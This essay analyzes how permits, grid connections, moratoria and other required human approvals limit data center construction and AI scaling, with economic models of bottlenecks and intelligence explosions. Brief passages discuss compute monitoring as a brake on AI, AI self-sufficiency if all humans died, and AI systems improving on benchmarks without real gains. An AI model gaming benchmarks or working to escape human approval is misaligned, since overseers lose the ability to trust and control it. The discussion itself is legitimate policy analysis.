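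Much of the delay comes after approval. Since 2020, developers have signed agreements to connect 103 gigawatts of power plants to PJM's grid, but only 23 gigawatts have entered service. POWER's *PJM’s First Reformed Queue Cycle Draws 811 Projects, 220 GW* reports that developers withdrew 26 gigawatts after signing, while another 54 gigawatts need nothing more from PJM. Many of those remaining projects are late, and developers name permits as their greatest obstacle. PJM has an interest in showing that its process is not to blame, but Campbell and colleagues also found that equipment, grid upgrades and local permits had become about as great an obstacle as the interconnection process.

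Officials may also have reasons not to hurry. *Unsnarling the Red Tape* (Chaudhri, Korth and colleagues, 2026) points out that agencies are often punished more for allowing something harmful than for delaying something useful. A reviewer who receives an AI system's report a month early may therefore spend that month checking it. Applicants will use AI too, and if an application costs almost nothing to prepare, agencies should expect to receive more applications.

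### Whether software may make the decision

How a grid operator automates, waives or halts its approvals depends mostly on engineering and its own approved rules. A government permit is an exercise of public power, so the law has to specify who may decide.

Since 2017, Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has let an authority issue a decision entirely by automated means if a law or regulation specifically allows it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgment that courts would leave to the authority. Another section requires the authority to consider relevant facts from the applicant that the automated process would miss.

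The German tax code specifically permits automation, so a computer can assess an ordinary tax return. For a data center's large bank of generators, the German authority must grant a permit if the plant meets the legal requirements. Because the authority has no discretion, Section 35a's second condition is no obvious obstacle to automating this permit, but the legislature would still have to pass a rule allowing it. A plan that requires officials to weigh competing uses of land fails the second condition because that involves discretion.

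American law has no general rule of this kind. Automating ministerial permits raises few legal problems because officials have no discretion over them. A 2022 California law requires many cities to automate rooftop solar permits. Culver City's *Expedited Solar Permits* explains that Symbium issues the permit in real time once the applicant pays, and that a person can review the plans for projects that the software rejects.

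Discretionary approvals are harder to automate. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", meaning that the responsible official must personally consider the evidence. Assistants may sift and summarize it. An AI system could presumably do the same, but an official who approves its recommendation without considering the evidence would violate the principle. Such a violation is hard to prove, because the Court later discouraged judges from questioning officials about how they reached a decision.

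Federal agencies generally need permission from Congress to hand their decisions to outsiders. Legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that machine learning can fit within such limits, because officials choose the goal and the algorithm is only optimized to meet it. They wrote about systems that predict a defined outcome. An AI agent that weighs jobs against noise and water use, by contrast, would have to choose how much each matters, which comes much closer to making policy.

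The law professor Danielle Citron showed in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that even simple automation can change policy unnoticed. Programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system, and the state applied them to real people. A coding error in a permit system could likewise reject lawful projects or approve unsafe ones in every case until somebody noticed.

Current federal policy requires agencies to keep human oversight of AI whose output is the main basis for decisions with significant legal effects. *Law-Following AI* proposes also requiring anyone who wants to deploy an AI agent with government power to show first that it follows the law. Legal immunities often protect the state and its agents from liability, so the threat of a lawsuit would restrain a government's AI less than a company's.

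County boards also have a reason to keep deciding for themselves, because residents who speak at a zoning hearing want to persuade people they can vote out. A state legislature could make approval of data centers in industrial districts ministerial, meaning that any application that meets the written conditions must be approved. Software could then check applications against those conditions. Legislators would have made the political choice when they wrote them.

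### Removing steps from the rules

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to speed up federal permits for data centers. It mainly covers AI data centers that add more than 100 megawatts of load, along with the power plants, lines and equipment that serve them. The order directs agencies to identify categories of work that need no detailed environmental study. It also creates a presumption that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not trigger review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA).

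Most data centers need no NEPA review, so the order helps mainly with pipelines, transmission lines and wetlands. In January 2026 the Army Corps of Engineers added data centers to a general permit for commercial buildings that lets a builder fill as much as half an acre of wetland or stream without an individual permit. A large campus could easily exceed that limit.

A change to air permits could save more time. In September 2025 EPA announced plans to let companies build the parts of a site that emit nothing before they receive an air permit for the rest. The agency would still take as long to decide on the turbines, but the developer could build the data hall in the meantime, at the risk of never getting the permit.

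In a 2025 budget law, Congress also let developers shorten the deadline for an environmental review by paying 125 percent of its expected cost. The deadline becomes six months for an assessment and one year for an impact statement. If the review would cost $2 million, the developer pays $2.5 million. The developer of a $30 billion campus would gladly pay the extra $500,000 to save a week. In December 2025 the House of Representatives passed a broader bill, the SPEED Act, which would narrow NEPA reviews and give opponents only 150 days to sue, and sent it to the Senate.

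The federal government can also supply the land. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for AI data centers and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Building there may avoid a county zoning vote, but the developer still needs power, as well as a federal lease that can require environmental review.

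Authorities can speed up approvals the most by using emergency powers. After Trump declared a national energy emergency in January 2025, the Interior Department announced procedures that cut an environmental assessment to about 14 days and an impact statement to about 28. The department approved a uranium mine in Utah in 11 days. These procedures cover energy and mineral projects on federal land, so they could speed up a data center's fuel supply more easily than the data center itself.

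Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the Energy Secretary can order power plants to run in an emergency, even if doing so conflicts with environmental law. Such orders last up to 90 days, and the Secretary can renew them. The Energy Department has used them to keep old coal plants open and, during a winter storm in January 2026, to let grid operators call on backup generators at data centers. These orders can keep existing equipment running but don't provide new infrastructure such as substations.

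### How fast China builds power lines

A government can save a lot of time when it controls the approvals, the builder and the money, as in China. In December 2020, China's state-owned grid company began building a power line of about 2,080 kilometers from the Baihetan dam in the southwest to Jiangsu province on the coast. The line can carry 8 gigawatts and entered service about 19 months later, in July 2022.

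The developers of SunZia, a transmission line from New Mexico to Arizona, applied for permission to cross federal land in 2008 and did not start building until 2023. SunZia is less than half as long and carries 3 gigawatts. It was unusually slow. T&D World's *Grid Planning Gaps Reveal Bottlenecks That Transmission Planners Must Address* cites a 2026 report by the Energy Systems Integration Group, which found that planning, permitting and building transmission in the United States usually takes five to ten years.

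The comparison is slightly unfair because the Chinese figure excludes planning before construction, but Chinese engineers built the whole line in less time than American developers often spend on permits. Software explains little of the difference. In China, the central government picks the route, a state company builds the line, and landowners and local opponents have few ways to stop it in court.

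A government with that much control can also stop a project quickly. Chinese authorities approve power lines fast, but they have also kept most of the licensed Nvidia chips out of the mainland.

### Moratoria

A moratorium suspends approvals for a whole class of projects, usually while officials write new rules. In August 2025, St. Charles, Missouri, stopped accepting data center applications for a year after residents opposed a large project. A developer cannot get approval during a moratorium by improving its application, because officials will not review it.

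Developers can rarely claim compensation for a building moratorium. In a 2002 case about Lake Tahoe, the Supreme Court held that a 32-month moratorium was not automatically a taking of property that the government had to pay for. State laws often set tighter limits on how long a moratorium can last. Minnesota, for example, normally limits a city's moratorium to one year and allows extensions only in certain cases.

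Towns or counties in at least 14 states had paused data centers by early 2026, according to the news site Tech Policy Press. State legislators in New York also introduced a bill for a three-year moratorium in February, when the magazine *Wired* counted at least six states with proposed pauses, including Georgia, Maryland, Oklahoma, Vermont and Virginia. Both counts predate the pause in Texas.

Most bills to pause data centers fail, but Maine nearly enacted one. In April its legislature voted to pause data centers above 20 megawatts until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill because it contained no exemption for a project at a former paper mill in Jay. She supported a pause in principle but did not want to lose that project's jobs.

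The effect of a moratorium depends largely on the area it covers. If a town stops one campus, the developer may find another site an hour away. A state can stop every site within its borders, but not those in neighboring states. The pause in Texas held up projects whose developers had already spent years on land and studies.

### Approvals as a deliberate brake

Most local moratoria aim to protect water, electricity bills and quiet neighborhoods. Some politicians and researchers want to use approvals to slow AI itself.

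In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new AI data centers, saying it would give democracy a chance to catch up with the technology. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill that would impose one until Congress passed safeguards for AI. More than 230 environmental groups had also called for a national halt, mainly because of concerns about energy, water and pollution.

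In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival, published a draft treaty that would cap the size of training runs and require any cluster more powerful than about 16 H100 chips to be kept in a monitored facility. Under such a treaty, an approval would depend on what the chips were for, which no zoning board or grid operator now asks.

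The argument for acting on hardware is that it is hard to hide. Sastry, Heim and colleagues explained in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that governments can detect and count AI chips and deny access to them, and that only a few companies make them. A gigawatt campus also needs substations, turbines and thousands of workers, all of which officials can see. A government that wanted more time to write safety rules would find it far easier to withhold a grid connection than to supervise every experiment in a laboratory.

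Existing permits are a poor tool for stopping dangerous AI development. An air regulator can legally refuse a turbine because of its emissions, but not because the data center might train a dangerous model. A zoning board has more freedom, since courts usually accept any plausible reason related to land use. A board worried about AI could cite noise, but that would not be its real reason, and the developer could resolve the complaint by installing quieter fans.

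A general halt would also stop data centers that run hospital records or ordinary websites, unless officials could tell them apart from those used for AI development. That is difficult at the permit stage because the same building can serve customers one year and train models the next. Developers would also keep the chips they already have and could go on improving their software. A national law aimed at large training runs would be more precise, but it would need inspectors who know what runs on the machines, and there are none yet.

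### Competition and backlash

One view is that competition will gradually eliminate these steps. Data centers bring construction jobs and tax revenue, so places that approve them quickly should attract the investment, and others will have to follow. Rival countries face the same pressure on a larger scale.

Singapore paused approvals for new data centers in 2019 because they used too much of its land and electricity. Developers turned to the Malaysian state of Johor, across a narrow strait, where land was cheap and officials welcomed them. Singapore ended its pause in 2022 and began to approve limited amounts of new capacity, with strict efficiency requirements.

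Competition had moved data centers to Johor, which had fewer checks, but the growth that followed led Johor to add its own. In 2024 it set up a committee to vet data centers, and the committee rejected about 30 percent of applications in its first months. In November 2025 Johor stopped approving the types of data center that use the most water for cooling.

The same thing happened faster in Texas, where open land and quick approvals attracted developers until a pro-business governor paused the queue. But growth does not always bring stricter rules. In Mississippi, regulators have continued to support xAI's turbines despite a lawsuit and public protest.

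Competition between governments has worked best on steps that one government controls and can easily waive, such as a state permit or a federal review. It has done less for grid connections, because a governor who wants a data center cannot create spare capacity on PJM's lines by offering developers better terms than a neighboring state. As the sites with spare power fill up, developers have fewer alternatives they can use as leverage.

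Backlash seems likely to grow with the size of the projects, because residents notice a power plant or a higher electricity bill far more than they notice a better model. The errors that Chaudhri and colleagues describe also become more visible. People will blame an official by name for approving a campus that causes blackouts, but few will hear about a campus that went to another state.

In 2025 and 2026 the federal government mostly removed approval steps for domestic construction, while states and towns added them. Washington could try to override the states, as FERC has begun to do for transmission service, but it would face opposition from voters in both parties and probably years of lawsuits. A developer planning a campus for 2029 therefore has to guess which approvals the site will need by then, as would an AI system that knew every current rule.

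## How far required human steps limit the speed of scaling

A required human step can delay each project, limit how many projects go ahead in a year, or cap the total. A developer can plan around a delay much more easily than around a cap.

### Delays, rate limits and ceilings

A delay makes each project finish later but doesn't reduce the number a developer can work on at once. If a developer starts one campus every month and each takes 30 months, a new campus opens every month from the thirtieth month on. Cutting the time to 20 months brings the first opening forward by ten months, but campuses still open at a rate of one a month.

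A rate limit caps the number of projects per year. Suppose a state's reviewers can finish 20 applications a year and developers submit 50. The queue grows by 30 every year, and a developer with a perfect application can at best move ahead of another developer. Staff shortages can turn a delay into a rate limit. ERCOT came close to this when its reviewers could not check all the submissions for its first group study on time.

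A ceiling is a fixed limit on the total. An example would be a law limiting a state's data centers to 10 gigawatts combined. A moratorium works like a ceiling while it lasts, and PJM's shortage of power does too, until someone builds more power plants.

Most steps in a data center project cause delays, which can also slow growth if each generation of data centers pays for the next. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes this loop in its models of AI progress, where more economic output pays for more computing power. Suppose lenders will finance a campus twice as large as the last one, but only once the last one has opened. Ten years after the first campus opens, the newest is 16 times as large as the first if each project takes 30 months, and 64 times as large if each takes 18 months.

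### Amdahl's law and a 30-month project

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the overall gain when only part of a job gets faster. If a fraction p of the original time speeds up by a factor s, the whole job speeds up by:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows without limit, the overall speedup approaches 1/(1 − p). A job that is 40 percent paperwork can therefore run at most 1.67 times as fast, however quickly an AI system does the paperwork.

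A hypothetical data center project takes 30 months, with 3 months of preparation and negotiation, then 9 of review, then 18 of construction and delivery.

| Change | Preparation (months) | Review (months) | Construction (months) | Total (months) | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 9 | 18 | 30 | 1 |
| Preparation ten times faster | 0.3 | 9 | 18 | 27.3 | 1.10 |
| Preparation and review ten times faster | 0.3 | 0.9 | 18 | 19.2 | 1.56 |
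| The same, but the law fixes 6 months of review | 0.3 | 6.3 | 18 | 24.6 | 1.22 |
| No paperwork time at all | 0 | 0 | 18 | 18 | 1.67 |

The developer's own AI system saves only 2.7 months, because it cannot speed up anyone else's work. If authorities automate their reviews, that saves another 8.1 months. But if the law requires six months of notice, comment and waiting, the schedule becomes 5.4 months longer again.

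Once both kinds of paperwork are fast, construction takes up 94 percent of the remaining time. A developer that only doubled its construction speed would finish in 21 months, nearly as early as one that automated all its paperwork and persuaded every authority to automate theirs.

The result depends heavily on the invented durations. If review took four years instead of nine months, the project would last 69 months, and making review ten times faster would save 43 months. In places with long grid queues, the human steps and the utility's construction work can affect the schedule more than everything the developer builds itself.

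### Overlapping steps and sites approved in advance

The calculation assumes that each stage starts when the previous one ends. Developers overlap the stages, so a project's finishing date depends on its critical path, the longest chain of dependent steps.

If the developer in the example starts site work and orders equipment on the day review begins, the nine months of review fit inside the 18 months of construction, and the project takes 21 months. Reviewing ten times faster would no longer save any time, but preparing ten times faster would still cut the total to 18.3 months. The developer risks losing its early spending if an authority refuses the project.

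If review takes two years, the same overlap leaves the finished building idle for six months. The project then takes 27 months, and faster construction would not shorten it. An AI system that reorganized the work could therefore help some projects more than a system that filled in forms faster, but it would first have to identify which step was delaying the project.

A developer can also get sites approved before it knows which ones it will need. The 12 months of preparation and review are then done by the time it decides to build, and the campus opens 18 months after the decision. The Abilene project benefited from this to some extent, since the city and county had approved a campus there before Crusoe proposed a larger one.

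Advance approval is cheap for a large company. At the $50,000 per megawatt that ERCOT required, ten one-gigawatt sites would tie up $500 million in deposits, less than 2 percent of Epoch AI's cost estimate for Abilene alone. But if every developer reserves ten sites to build one, the queue fills with projects that nobody intends to finish, the problem Texas was trying to solve. Approvals can also expire or lose their value when the rules change.

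A developer with a stock of approved sites can expand quickly until it has used them up. After that, it can build only as fast as authorities approve new ones. If a sudden improvement in AI made developers want ten times as many data centers, they would reach this limit within a couple of years, because they would not have applied for that many in advance.

### How far AI can make up for a shortage of people

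Amdahl's law describes tasks that have to happen whatever else a company does. Economists use a more general measure, the elasticity of substitution (σ), for how far more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. Inputs are complements when σ is below 1, so a shortage of one limits total output, and substitutes when σ is above 1, so enough of one can replace the other.

A production function with constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, turns this into numbers. With AI input A, human input H and equal weights, output is:

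Y = (½A^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

With σ = 0.5 and human input fixed at 1, output is Y = 2A/(A + 1), where A is the AI input. Output starts at 1 when A = 1 and approaches 2 as A grows, so even unlimited AI input would only double output.

| Elasticity σ | Output with AI input 10 | Output with AI input 100 | Output with unlimited AI input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
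| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.33 | 30.25 | No limit |

Output has a ceiling if the elasticity of substitution is even slightly below 1, though possibly a very high one, and no ceiling if the elasticity is 1 or more.

Benjamin Jones points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) that Amdahl's law averages the speeds of the parts in the same way as a model with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. He also cites a study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found an elasticity of about 0.5 in the median field. But that study measured how people of different ability combine in a team, so it is only indirect evidence about people and AI.

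In Jones's model, a research organization can move money between machines and people. If it starts by spending half of its budget on each and its machines then become infinitely productive, it can spend nearly everything on people. At σ = 0.5, output then quadruples, compared with doubling when human input is fixed.

Data center projects have two kinds of human step that differ in this way. A developer can hire more executives to sign contracts and, though it takes longer, more engineers. The fixed version fits official approvals better, because the developer cannot add a second county board.

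The share of tasks that AI can take over also matters more than how good it is at them. Jones starts with machines accounting for a third of research spending and σ = 0.5. Infinitely capable AI would then make research at most 4 times as fast if it took over a quarter of the tasks people now do, and at most 225 times as fast if it took over 90 percent.

### Weak links

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies similar reasoning to the whole economy. It calls a task a weak link if a shortage of it holds back everything else. When σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1, every task is a weak link, and perfecting just one achieves little.

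Their simplest example is software, which makes up about 2 percent of the American economy. Suppose AI did all of that work with infinite productivity and nothing else changed. At σ = 0.5, total output would rise by about 2 percent. The general formula for the new level of output, as a multiple of the old one, is:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here s is the share of costs that the perfected tasks accounted for. If AI perfected cognitive work worth a third of the economy, output would rise by 50 percent at σ = 0.5 and by less than 20 percent at σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer.

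Jones and Tonetti also consider an economy in which AI perfects 95 percent of tasks, but people always have to do the other 5 percent. Their examples include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night and "negotiating a delicate business deal". Output would eventually rise 20-fold at σ = 0.5 and about 3.6-fold at σ = 0.3. After that, the economy could grow only as fast as people got better at the remaining tasks, which they assume is half a percent a year.

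In the main simulation of a paper Charles Jones co-wrote, average income in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would be at today's growth rate. If machines everywhere improved as fast as they have in the computer industry and AI could eventually do every task, growth would instead explode around 2060. These dates deserve little confidence, because the paper is preliminary and its history of which tasks machines took over comes largely from asking ChatGPT. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), which Jones wrote alone, concludes more generally that growth speeds up only after AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links, the tasks that limit overall output.

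An essay in reply, *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), traces much of the disagreement about AI and growth to this point. Economists treat weak links as serious constraints, while many people in the AI industry expect large effects within years.

By the earlier estimate, carefully reviewing every document before signing it adds up to less than 0.01 percent of the cost of a campus like Abilene. If that were the only work left to people, then under the formula output could rise about 10,000-fold at σ = 0.5, or 50-fold at σ = 0.3, before signing limited it.

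That calculation uses spending on a task to estimate how important the task is. This works for signatures, because a company can buy more of them, but not for official approvals. A zoning vote costs a developer very little, yet a developer that loses the vote cannot simply buy another one. Approvals can therefore limit scaling much more than their share of the budget suggests.

### Bottleneck work and human verification

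*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) defines a bottleneck more exactly. A type of work is a bottleneck if, as the economy's output grows without limit, either the quantity of that work or the value of one more unit of it must also grow without limit. Work is supplementary if output can keep growing while both stay within bounds.

Restrepo suggests that energy production, decision making and national security are likely bottlenecks, and that hospitality, the arts and judicial work are supplementary. He shows that AI eventually takes over all bottleneck work. If only people could do some of it, their limited effort would hold back a growing economy, and the reward for automating that work would rise until someone automated it.

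His proof assumes that computers can do every kind of work at some finite cost. A law that reserves a task for people breaks this assumption. No amount of computing power lets a program hold an engineer's license, so the cost of automating the engineer's seal is effectively infinite until the law changes.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) examines growth when some tasks have infinite automation costs. It concerns physical work that is hard for robots, so applying its result to legal requirements is an analogy. When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, the human tasks slow growth but never stop it. If those tasks have a weight of 10 percent and human effort stays constant while computing power grows by 50 percent a year, output grows by about 44 percent a year.

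Under Restrepo's definition, whether a permit is a bottleneck depends on how much capacity the law lets it cover. If each permit covers at most one gigawatt, a developer that wants a thousand gigawatts needs a thousand permits, and permits are a bottleneck. If a permit can cover a campus of any size, computing capacity can in principle grow without more permits.

The last bottleneck could instead be human checking, which Catalini and colleagues expect to become the main limit on growth. They note that people adopted AI first for chat, images and short pieces of code, where they can check the result in seconds.

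But in their own account, companies also use AI output that nobody has checked, because it is profitable. A shortage of human checkers would then limit how much AI output people can safely rely on, while the amount of output kept growing. The shortage would slow construction only where a check is compulsory. In most places, for example, a company cannot get a building permit without an engineer's seal, though it can skip reading an invoice.

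Compulsory checking can grow more slowly than construction, because a developer that builds the same data hall 20 times can reuse most of the engineering. Its engineers can then concentrate on what differs between sites, such as soil, wind and local codes.

Verification should slow AI research less than most work, because researchers can measure whether a new training method improves a model. But Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI systems could get better at the benchmarks used in AI research without getting better at the wider range of tasks that matter to the economy. Someone would then have to check whether gains on the benchmarks carried over to those tasks.

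### Where the models fit badly

All of these models give pessimistic results when human input stays fixed. But the same number of data center approvals can allow ten times as much computing power, because one vote or permit can cover a gigawatt as well as 100 megawatts. If a state approved 20 campuses a year, building each at a gigawatt instead of 100 megawatts would raise the total from 2 gigawatts a year to 20.

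In the CES example with σ = 0.5, this is like raising the human input from 1 to 10 without hiring anyone. The most that unlimited AI could achieve would rise from 2 to 20.

Building larger campuses only partly avoids these limits. Larger campuses attract more opposition, need more new power lines and, by Epoch AI's estimates, take longer to build. An existing grid that could supply 100 megawatts to a site may also be unable to supply a gigawatt there. Developers have already gained much of the benefit by moving to gigawatt campuses. Another tenfold increase would mean ten-gigawatt campuses, each equal to more than a tenth of peak demand on ERCOT's grid.

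Changes in the law can also loosen or tighten these limits. A legislature can immediately turn a human task into an automated one by letting software issue permits, while a moratorium reduces the supply of approvals to zero. In the economic models, the elasticity is a property of technology, but for legal steps lawmakers partly choose it.

In the model from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), better technology steadily shrinks the share of research tasks that only people can do. That is plausible for tasks that are too hard for today's systems, but better AI doesn't reduce the number of documents that the law requires a responsible official to certify. Those documents could therefore become a larger part of the remaining human work as AI takes over the rest, at least until legislators change the requirements.

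### Software progress on a fixed stock of chips

The biggest weakness of permits as a limit on AI progress is that a developer can improve its software without a new one. If software-only progress could continue for long, AI research would speed up in existing data centers while human steps in construction delayed larger ones.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) models the amount of AI research labor as computing power multiplied by efficiency (L = CA). If researchers make their AI systems twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Those systems can then look for the next improvement, so research labor grows even if computing power stays fixed.

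A larger workforce duplicates some of its own work, and new ideas get harder to find. Both effects limit how much progress speeds up. Suppose that doubling efficiency raises useful research effort by 60 percent but makes the next improvement of the same size 40 percent harder. Progress would then run about 14 percent faster after each doubling. If the two figures were reversed, progress would run about 12 percent slower after each doubling and gradually fade.

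*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on which effect is stronger. The group includes researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They rely mainly on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of the "returns to research effort". A value above 1 means progress accelerates once AI does all the research. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9.

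Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if the returns stayed that high and nothing else slowed it. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks, much less than it takes to build a data center.

#### Whether experiments need more chips

The main objection is that research also needs computing power for experiments. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips may have more ideas than they can test. Whether this stops them depends on the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labor, and estimates of it conflict.

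Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity in two ways, using how the companies divided their spending between computing power and staff as prices changed.

| Version | What computing power provides | Estimated elasticity | Meaning for software-only progress |
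|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Raw computing power for research | 2.58 | More research labor can replace computing power, so acceleration is possible |
| Frontier experiments | Experiments nearly as large as the leading models | −0.10, or effectively zero | Research stalls without more experiments |

The two versions used the same data, but the price of an experiment fell in the first and rose in the second. The first version priced raw computing power, which became much cheaper compared with researchers' wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on it, which suggests that they used it in place of people. The second version priced an experiment near the size of the largest models, and those models grew so fast that such an experiment became more expensive. In that version, companies spent more on the input whose price was rising, as they would if they could not do without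 it.

A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If it is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. At any elasticity below 1, Whitfill and Wu find that software progress could explode only if new ideas got easier to find as research advanced. In that case, a constant number of human researchers would have been enough to start an explosion, which they consider implausible.

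Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company for one year. They had no figures for research computing at most companies, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong, because it keeps the number of possible frontier experiments constant. The data also end before AI systems did much research themselves.

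The two versions differ mainly on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips for one full-scale experiment. If it can get a reliable answer from a model a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand experiments. If AI researchers then learn to get the same answer from a model a ten-thousandth of the size, they can run ten thousand on the same chips.

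Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed on whether small experiments predict results at larger scales. Researchers can already predict some results from very small models, but a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Chan and colleagues think a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and nobody has published enough data to tell whether they must.

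The historical record is weaker evidence for software-only progress than it looks. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the training needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 by 2026. But researchers made those improvements while their computing power was growing quickly, and nobody has seen how fast software improves when the number of chips stays the same.

#### How close the feedback is to sustaining itself

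Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, have tried to measure the feedback directly. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. By their calculation, progress would speed up without any growth in chips or staff if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate the figure has been about 9 percent since companies introduced coding agents.

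This rough calculation, based partly on how much engineers say AI helps them, suggests that AI progress had not become self-sustaining by September 2026, although the figure has been rising. It assumes that shortages of chips, data or human researchers do not weaken the feedback later.

Amdahl's law also applies inside the laboratory. Training a leading model can take three months or more. If a new generation took nine months of research and then three months of training, even instant research would make the cycle only four times as fast. Chan and colleagues note that developers can partly avoid this wait by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training run. With more efficient methods, developers would also need less training to reach a given level of ability.

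Even a long halt in data center approvals might do little to slow software progress if research labor can replace computing power. Otherwise, permits, contracts and grid connections also limit AI research, because they determine how quickly researchers get more chips.

If authorities stopped granting approvals, the supply of computing power would keep growing for some time. In the 30-month example, campuses that authorities had already approved would keep opening for another 18 months. Developers could also replace old chips in existing buildings with new ones that do more calculations for the same electricity. Those replacements need a seller and a contract, but usually no new grid connection.

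## Whether these steps count in claims of fully automated AI research

Developers and forecasters use "fully automated AI research" for several milestones. Most of their definitions cover the work of researchers and engineers and do not mention contracts or permits. A company could therefore meet such a definition while its officers still sign its power contracts.

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, writes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that people who expect powerful AI within a few years can easily double or triple their median forecast by changing their definition of powerful AI.

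### Cotra's 25 percent test

Cotra would count the leading AI company's research as fully automated if the company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25 percent. A year's worth of progress would then take less than 16 months. In her predictions for 2026, also in Planned Obsolescence, she called the threshold arbitrary and gave a 10 percent chance that a company would pass the test by the end of the year.

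The test compares the company with and without its technical staff. The lawyers, permit managers and finance chief keep their jobs in both cases, so a human signature on a power contract would not make a claim of fully automated AI research false. A long wait for a grid connection would not either, because it would delay the company with or without those staff. Permits would affect the result only if the fired engineers had helped to obtain them, for instance by preparing models for a grid study, and the AI systems did that work worse.

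Cotra does not say who belongs to the technical staff. An engineer who designs substations for the company might lose her job under the test, while one who does the same work at an outside firm would keep hers. Cotra also expects human researchers to still set broad goals, such as finding algorithms that learn from less data, while thousands of AI agents run the experiments. It is unclear who would set those goals if the company had fired its technical staff.

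### Research and production

In a later post, Cotra describes three thresholds that AI could cross in any sector. AI reaches adequacy when machines can produce at least some output without people. Agriculture has not reached this threshold, because tractors and harvesters do not run farms alone, and output would fall by 100 percent if people stopped working. AI reaches parity when removing the AI systems would slow the sector more than removing the people. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would increase output. Cotra thinks chess has already reached supremacy, because a human partner adds nothing to a computer's play.

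She considers her 25 percent test somewhat harder to pass than parity. For example, a laboratory that would lose 70 percent of its speed without AI and 60 percent without people would have passed parity but would be far from passing her test.

Cotra applies the thresholds separately to AI research and AI production. Production includes chips, chip factories, the equipment in those factories, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI systems. Power contracts and building permits seem to fall under production, although she mentions neither.

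If officials count as workers in the production sector, machines could not reach full adequacy while the law required a county board to approve each new power plant. If officials do not count, adequacy depends only on what AI systems and robots can do. Cotra's description of supremacy fits the second reading better. She means that people would be worse than useless at any physical goal whose success an alien could judge, such as generating energy or mining ore. An alien could see whether a power plant was running, but would have to learn human law to know whether it had a valid permit.

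Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity about two years later and supremacy within another year. She thinks production would then follow mainly as companies deployed AI in enough places and built enough robots and other machines for it to control. Permits could delay this part of her forecast the most, because new factories and power plants would need them.

#### AI that could outlive people

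Cotra also forecasts self-sufficient AI, which she places well before supremacy in production. In Planned Obsolescence, she defines self-sufficient AI as AI systems and infrastructure that could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died. She thinks this is more likely than not within ten years.

Legal steps would disappear in that scenario, because no utility company would be left to sign a contract and no official to refuse a permit. But the AI systems would need enough robots, mines and power plants to survive, and people would have had to approve many of these beforehand. Cotra accepts that the milestone depends on how widely people deploy AI as well as on what it can do.

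She doubts that regulation, culture or physical obstacles would delay the AI industry's use of capable systems by more than a couple of years, partly because AI companies could take over work that slower suppliers had not automated. This would help with counterparty consent. A developer that owned a turbine factory would not have to wait for another manufacturer to sell to it, though it would still need an air permit to run the turbines.

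### What Clark and Forethought leave out

In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark puts the chance of "no-human-involved" AI research by the end of 2028 at 60 percent or more, and the chance for 2027 at 30 percent. Taken literally, "no-human-involved" rules out even one human signature in the process.

Clark's own explanations are less strict. One describes an AI system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor", and another describes a leading model that is able to train its successor. Both are about what the system is able to do, so a system with that ability would still qualify if a finance chief signed the power contract.

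His evidence also points to the less strict meaning. He cites tests in which AI systems reproduce research papers, speed up training code and fine-tune small models, but none in which they obtain chips or electricity. In the fine-tuning test, the best systems scored 25 to 28 percent in April, compared with 51 percent for versions made by human researchers. A system could match the human score without doing any work on power contracts.

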